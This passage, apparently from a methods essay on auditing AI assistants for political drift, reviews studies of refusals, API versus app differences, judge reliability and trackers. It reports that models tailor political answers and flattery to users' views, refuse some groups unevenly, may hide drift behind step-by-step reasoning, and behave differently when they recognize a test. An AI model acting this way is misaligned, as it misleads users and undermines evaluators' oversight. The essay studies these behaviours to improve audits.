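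The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, and rewording a question does not create an independent pair. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses 30 questions about whether a model seeks resources it doesn't need, each in six wordings. Kaplan counts these as 30 questions in the statistics, not 180. Similarly, asking 78 political questions ten times each does not provide 784 independent pairs. Repeats make the estimate for each question more precise, but they can't show whether the result holds for other questions.

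Asymmetry is harder to detect than drift because its formula combines the scores after the left and right texts and uses the control score twice, which adds more error. If the errors in the scores are independent and of similar size, detecting an asymmetry takes about three times as many questions as detecting a net drift of the same size. Few audits could establish that an asymmetry of 0.08 is real.

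Kaplan recommends testing the audit before relying on it. An auditor can compare two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference, and can also create a change of known strength to see whether the audit detects it. Kaplan did this by training two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and varying the harmful share. For political drift, an auditor could use reading material in which a quarter, half or all of the passages favour one side.

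If the product allows it, an auditor should test the assistant with step-by-step reasoning both on and off, because reasoning may hide drift. One of Kaplan's models could reason before answering. With reasoning off, its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share of its training set rose. With reasoning on, they looked no different from those of a model trained on correct advice until that share reached 90 percent. Those results were not about politics, and nobody has tested whether reasoning also hides the effects of partisan reading.

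### When the assistant declines to answer

Refusals have no obvious value on a stance scale, so the way an auditor handles them can create drift or hide it. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions, giving 40 left-leaning answers (scored −1), 40 right-leaning answers (+1) and 20 neutral answers (0), for an average of 0. After reading a conservative essay, it refuses to answer 30 of the questions on which it had leaned left, and its other answers stay the same. The average rises to +0.43 if the auditor drops the refusals and to +0.30 if the auditor counts them as neutral. If the auditor compares only the questions that the assistant answered both times, there is no shift.

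None of these figures is enough alone, because the assistant adopted no new right-leaning positions but stopped expressing most of its left-leaning ones. An audit should report the shift on questions the assistant answered both times and, separately, how many left-leaning and right-leaning answers it stopped giving.

Timoneda built a preregistered experiment around this point, using 7,500 conversations between scripted users and six systems: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Mistral Small 3.2 and Gemma 4 31B. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a control with nothing at stake, pineapple on pizza.

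Users revealed a randomly assigned political identity over seven messages. On abortion, the five identities ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and some users revealed nothing. The user then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Every combination of system, topic and identity had 50 conversations. Two model judges classified whether each answer took a position, then scored any position from 0 to 10. On abortion, 0 meant illegal in all cases and 10 meant legal in all cases.

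| System | Abortion answers refused | Movement towards the user per step of identity | Answers behind that figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 0.79 | 649 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 0.30 | 65 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.73 | 122 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 1.53 | 178 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 0.43 | 135 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | none | 0 |

If refusals count as 5, five of the six systems look moderate. But Gemma refused everyone, whereas Claude took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users and in only about 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. GPT-5.5 answered nearly everyone and gave liberal users much more pro-choice answers than it gave conservative users. Timoneda uses the term "speech regime" for whom a system answers and what it tells them.

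The movement figures are much less certain for the systems that rarely answered. Timoneda also calculated them under worst-case assumptions about the refused answers, and only GPT-5.5's movement on abortion was still clearly towards the user.

"Refusal" also has a broad meaning here, covering answers that set out both sides without endorsing either. Anthropic and OpenAI would regard many such answers as a success, so a high refusal rate is not a fault in itself. But Claude treated strongly conservative users differently from everyone else, which is a problem whether or not these answers count as refusals, because a user can't see that someone else got a different kind of reply.

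This restraint depends on the subject. All six systems moved towards the user's taste in pizza, and all condemned Nazism even to a user sympathetic to it. On climate change, four systems gave almost the same answer to everyone. On a scale where 10 was the scientific consensus, Grok scored 9.64 for users who had revealed nothing but 6.78 for strong sceptics. Gemma kept to the consensus when it answered, but declined to take a position in nearly half of its replies to sceptics. An audit that tested only abortion, or only climate change, would have described most of these systems wrongly.

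Timoneda also scored the systems' replies while users were still explaining their views on abortion. By the fourth statement, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.92 for strongly conservative users and 6.91 for strongly liberal ones. DeepSeek later refused three-quarters of the direct questions, so an auditor who scored only those answers would miss most of the accommodation. This analysis was exploratory and not part of the registered plan.

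### Two versions of Grok with nearly the same average

Timoneda ran the same abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before the main study tested Grok 4.3. With refusals counted as 5, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72, which looks like a small change on a ten-point scale.

The answers that took a position had changed much more. Grok 3 rarely took a position until the user pressed a second time, and then it mostly answered liberals. It agreed with users on both sides, and its answers scored 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 took positions from the first question. Its answers still moved towards conservatives, averaging 3.58 for moderate conservatives and 0.83 for strong ones, but its answers to strong liberals now scored between 3.9 and 4.7.

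The average hides this because refusals pull it toward the middle of the scale. If a system refuses 85 percent of the time and each refusal counts as 5, its average must lie between 4.25 and 5.75, even if all its other answers are at one extreme.

This comparison is weaker than the main experiment. The February conversations came from an archive that predated the registered plan, one judge scored both versions, and some averages are based on very few answers. Timoneda can't say whether xAI intended the change. xAI no longer offers Grok 3, so no one can repeat the February test. An auditor therefore has to save every answer during the test.

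Auditors also have to track changes between releases, although these are not political drift. A new version may start from a different political position, respond more strongly to the same text, or stop answering some users, so a limit that held for the old version may not hold for the new one.

When refusals fall mostly on one political side, dropping them, as Yang and colleagues did, still leaves the average of the remaining answers distorted. The Grok comparison is a reason to report the share of questions answered next to every score, for each kind of user.

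### Programming access and the product people use

Timoneda accessed the three commercial systems through an API, which lets software send requests straight to a model. Most researchers do the same because it is fast and cheap. But most people use apps, and API results don't reflect some of the layers that developers add to those apps.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the API with the ChatGPT app. A language model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, half through the API and half in the app, where research assistants pasted in every message by hand. Human graders found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and support for delusions, from GPT-4o through the API as in the app. For GPT-5 the difference was smaller, and there was more harmful behaviour in the app. An auditor therefore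 can't adjust API results to match the app by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 API results for GPT-5 with another project's results from August. The model showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in August and roughly the reverse in October, although its name in the API hadn't changed. Differences between the two teams' set-ups could account for part of the reversal, and each comparison rests on only 14 conversations. The safest response is to request a dated version of a model where the developer offers one, and to repeat the baseline where it doesn't.

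In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through both the API and the chatbot interface. They turned off memory, opened a new browser profile for each trial, switched off web search or told the model not to use it, and submitted each matching pair of requests within seconds. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API.

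The gap between the app and the API was largest on a test of sycophancy, which matters more for a political audit. In this test, a user describes a personal conflict, and then the researchers reverse who was in the right. Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with the user in both versions more often in the app than through the API, by 28 points. The difference was 19 points for one mode of Gemini 3 Flash.

The apps were also less consistent than the API. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, two runs of the same question agreed in 96.5 percent of cases through the API and 90.9 percent in the app. An auditor who measures the variation between runs through the API and then tests the app will underestimate that variation and mistake some of it for drift.

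Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the apps through the API by adding circulated copies of the apps' system prompts to their requests. This made the API about as consistent as the apps but hardly changed the gap in accuracy. They could not confirm that the apps and the API used the same model, so part of the gap may come from different versions.

Drift is a difference between two scores, so a gap between API and app results cancels out only if it is the same for both scores, and there is little reason to expect that. For example, an app may pass the model only excerpts from a long upload, while an auditor using the API places the whole text in the context. A reasonable compromise is to run all the questions through the API and a smaller random selection in the app, and to report both results.

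### Wording and model judges

The wording of a question can change an assistant's position even when the assistant has read no partisan material. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026), nine models answered questions on 24 issues, such as who owns Crimea, with each question worded three ways. Every model reversed its position on at least one issue. The study didn't repeat any wording, so some reversals may be noise.

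Alali and colleagues also put brief arguments before the questions. An argument against the model's position changed its majority answer in 45 of 216 cases, and arguments for both sides changed it in 37. Since these prompts also reworded the question, much of the apparent persuasion may have come from the new wording. An audit should therefore ask each question in several wordings, and use every wording both before and after the assistant reads the partisan material.

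The language of the question can also change a model's position. Across seven disputes between countries with different languages, the models' positions reversed in 36.7 percent of cases when the question was asked in the other country's language. In a dispute over the Aegean islands, GPT-4o-mini's answers favoured Greece when the question was in Greek and Turkey when it was in Turkish. The results of an audit in English may therefore not hold for users who write in another language.

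Free-text answers need a judge, and model judges usually seem accurate in the checks that researchers report. Alali and colleagues had people check 60 of their judge's labels, and 58 were correct. With a sample that small, the true error rate could be as high as about 11 percent. Timoneda's two model judges agreed on 94 percent of classifications and their scores correlated at 0.92, but the correlation with a human coder was only 0.74. The two models may share tendencies that people don't have, or the one human coder may have been inconsistent.

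Human graders are also imperfect. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the two human graders' scores for individual behaviours correlated at only 0.41, and each grader agreed more with the model judge than with the other human. An auditor should have several people from both political sides grade a sample of answers, and report how often they agree with one another and with the model judge.

A constant slant in the judge does less harm in a drift audit than in a test of where an assistant stands. If the judge scores every answer 0.1 too far to the left, the error disappears when the auditor subtracts one score from another. Kaplan makes this argument in general terms, but adds that a judge can't detect a change that falls entirely within its blind spots.

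For politics, the more likely problem is a judge that is less sensitive to one side. If the judge rated mildly left-leaning answers as neutral but detected mildly right-leaning ones, the audit would miss a small drift to the left but count an equal drift to the right in full. It would then report an asymmetry that the judge had created. To check for this, the auditor can have the judge score pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning answers that people have rated as equally far from the centre.

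The judge should also not know which text the assistant read, and the auditor needs to use the same judge for every release of the assistant. If the judge's developer retires it, the auditor can have the new judge rescore the saved answers from earlier audits.

### Assistants that recognize a test

A model may behave differently if the situation looks like a test. Kaplan cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize that it was being tested. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* found that models partly adapt to whoever seems to be asking. Few real users upload a manifesto and then ask for a choice between "support" and "oppose" on gun control, so a model may recognize that sequence as a test.

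Asking the same questions in every condition cancels out any effect of test recognition that is constant across conditions. It doesn't correct for an assistant that starts treating the conversation as a test only after the partisan text and then gives more balanced answers, which would make the drift look smaller than it is in ordinary use. Kaplan compared results from the questions that looked most like tests with results from the others and found no sign of a difference, but could not rule out an effect.

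An auditor can write some of the questions as ordinary requests, such as a request for help with an email to a councillor about rent control, and the rest as survey-style questions. If the assistant drifts much more on the ordinary requests, the audit should rely on those.

### Who could run such audits

Developers are in the best position to audit an assistant for political drift, because they can test a model before release, keep old versions for comparison, and record exactly what was in the context. But they have an interest in a favorable result, so their figures are more credible if they publish the questions, the texts and all the answers.

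Universities, journalists and civil society groups need little more than money to run the API part of the audit. Testing the apps is slower. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours to avoid burdening the companies. Three repeats of 784 questions under five conditions come to 11,760 answers for each form of question, which would take almost ten days without a break at that pace, not counting the messages that deliver the texts.

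The legal position is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues warn that the terms of service may restrict automated use of the apps, even for research. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) note that some social media companies have taken legal action against public-interest researchers, and they want legislators to protect researchers who audit AI products. Kirgis and colleagues ask companies for an API that behaves as much like the app as possible, which would remove much of the need to automate the apps.

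The most useful access for a drift audit would let an outside auditor choose a dated version of the product, turn memory and search on or off, and see everything the system placed in the context. The auditor could then tell whether an answer changed because of the partisan text, a retrieved page or a stored memory. None of this requires access to the model's weights.

Accounts created for the test contain no personal data, so the auditor can use them without anyone's consent. Realistic memories, however, belong to real people. Volunteers have to consent to the use of their memories and should be able to see what the researchers collect, as participants in the Princeton field audit could. These memories may also mention friends or relatives who haven't consented, which is a reason to keep only the scores where possible.

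Researchers should not give one-sided texts to volunteers' own accounts when memory is on. The product might store something from the text and use it in later answers, so the experiment could cause the drift it was meant to measure. Test accounts with invented histories are safer for that part of the audit, though less realistic.

### What continuous monitoring covers

A single audit covers only the days of the test. Metaxa and Engler argue for continuous monitoring, partly because nobody can find out now what an assistant would have answered last year. Their tracker, AI Watchman, sends the same queries on hundreds of topics every week. It recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals on abortion in September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication. The rate returned to normal a week later. Metaxa and Engler acknowledge that the timing doesn't prove a connection,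 but a single audit would probably have missed the change.

Preliminary research suggests repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times to get a reliable result on a particular question, such as whether refusals on abortion have risen. An audit that measures only the average drift over hundreds of questions can use fewer repeats.

TrackingAI, a website created by Maxim Lott, takes the simpler approach of putting the forced-choice statements of the Political Compass Test to many models every day. This makes it easy to compare models and notice sudden changes. If a model refuses to answer, the site asks up to ten times. If it still gets no answer, it uses the model's most recent answer for the score and marks the refusal. A model that stopped answering political questions altogether could therefore keep its old position on the chart.

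Academic trackers have covered more kinds of questions, usually for a limited time. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* queried models almost daily from July to November 2024. According to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*, the questions included cues such as "I am a Republican", and some of the models could search the web. The researchers left out consumer chatbots, mainly because of query limits and doubts about the results' validity. In a later project, which Vasilyev summarizes, Bruno Nogueira and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude political questions every week for 36 weeks. They found a small shift to the right, often around a new release, and more hedging.

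All of these trackers mainly measure an assistant's starting position. They can show that a release has moved it, and those with search may pick up changes in the news. None of them gives the assistant a partisan document and compares the result with a control, so an assistant could become twice as easy to sway without its chart visibly changing.

The companies' published evaluations have the same gap. A developer could fill it by taking conversations from users who consent, removing the uploaded document, and regenerating the later political answers. Comparing the two sets of answers would measure the drift caused by documents people actually upload, although removing a document would also change any answer that was supposed to be about it.

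Outside trackers could add a small version of the exposure test to their weekly questions, using a few pairs of matched partisan texts and a control. They would have to keep some of the texts unpublished and replace them from time to time. Otherwise a developer could train an assistant to resist those particular texts, and its results would improve even if new texts swayed it as easily as before.
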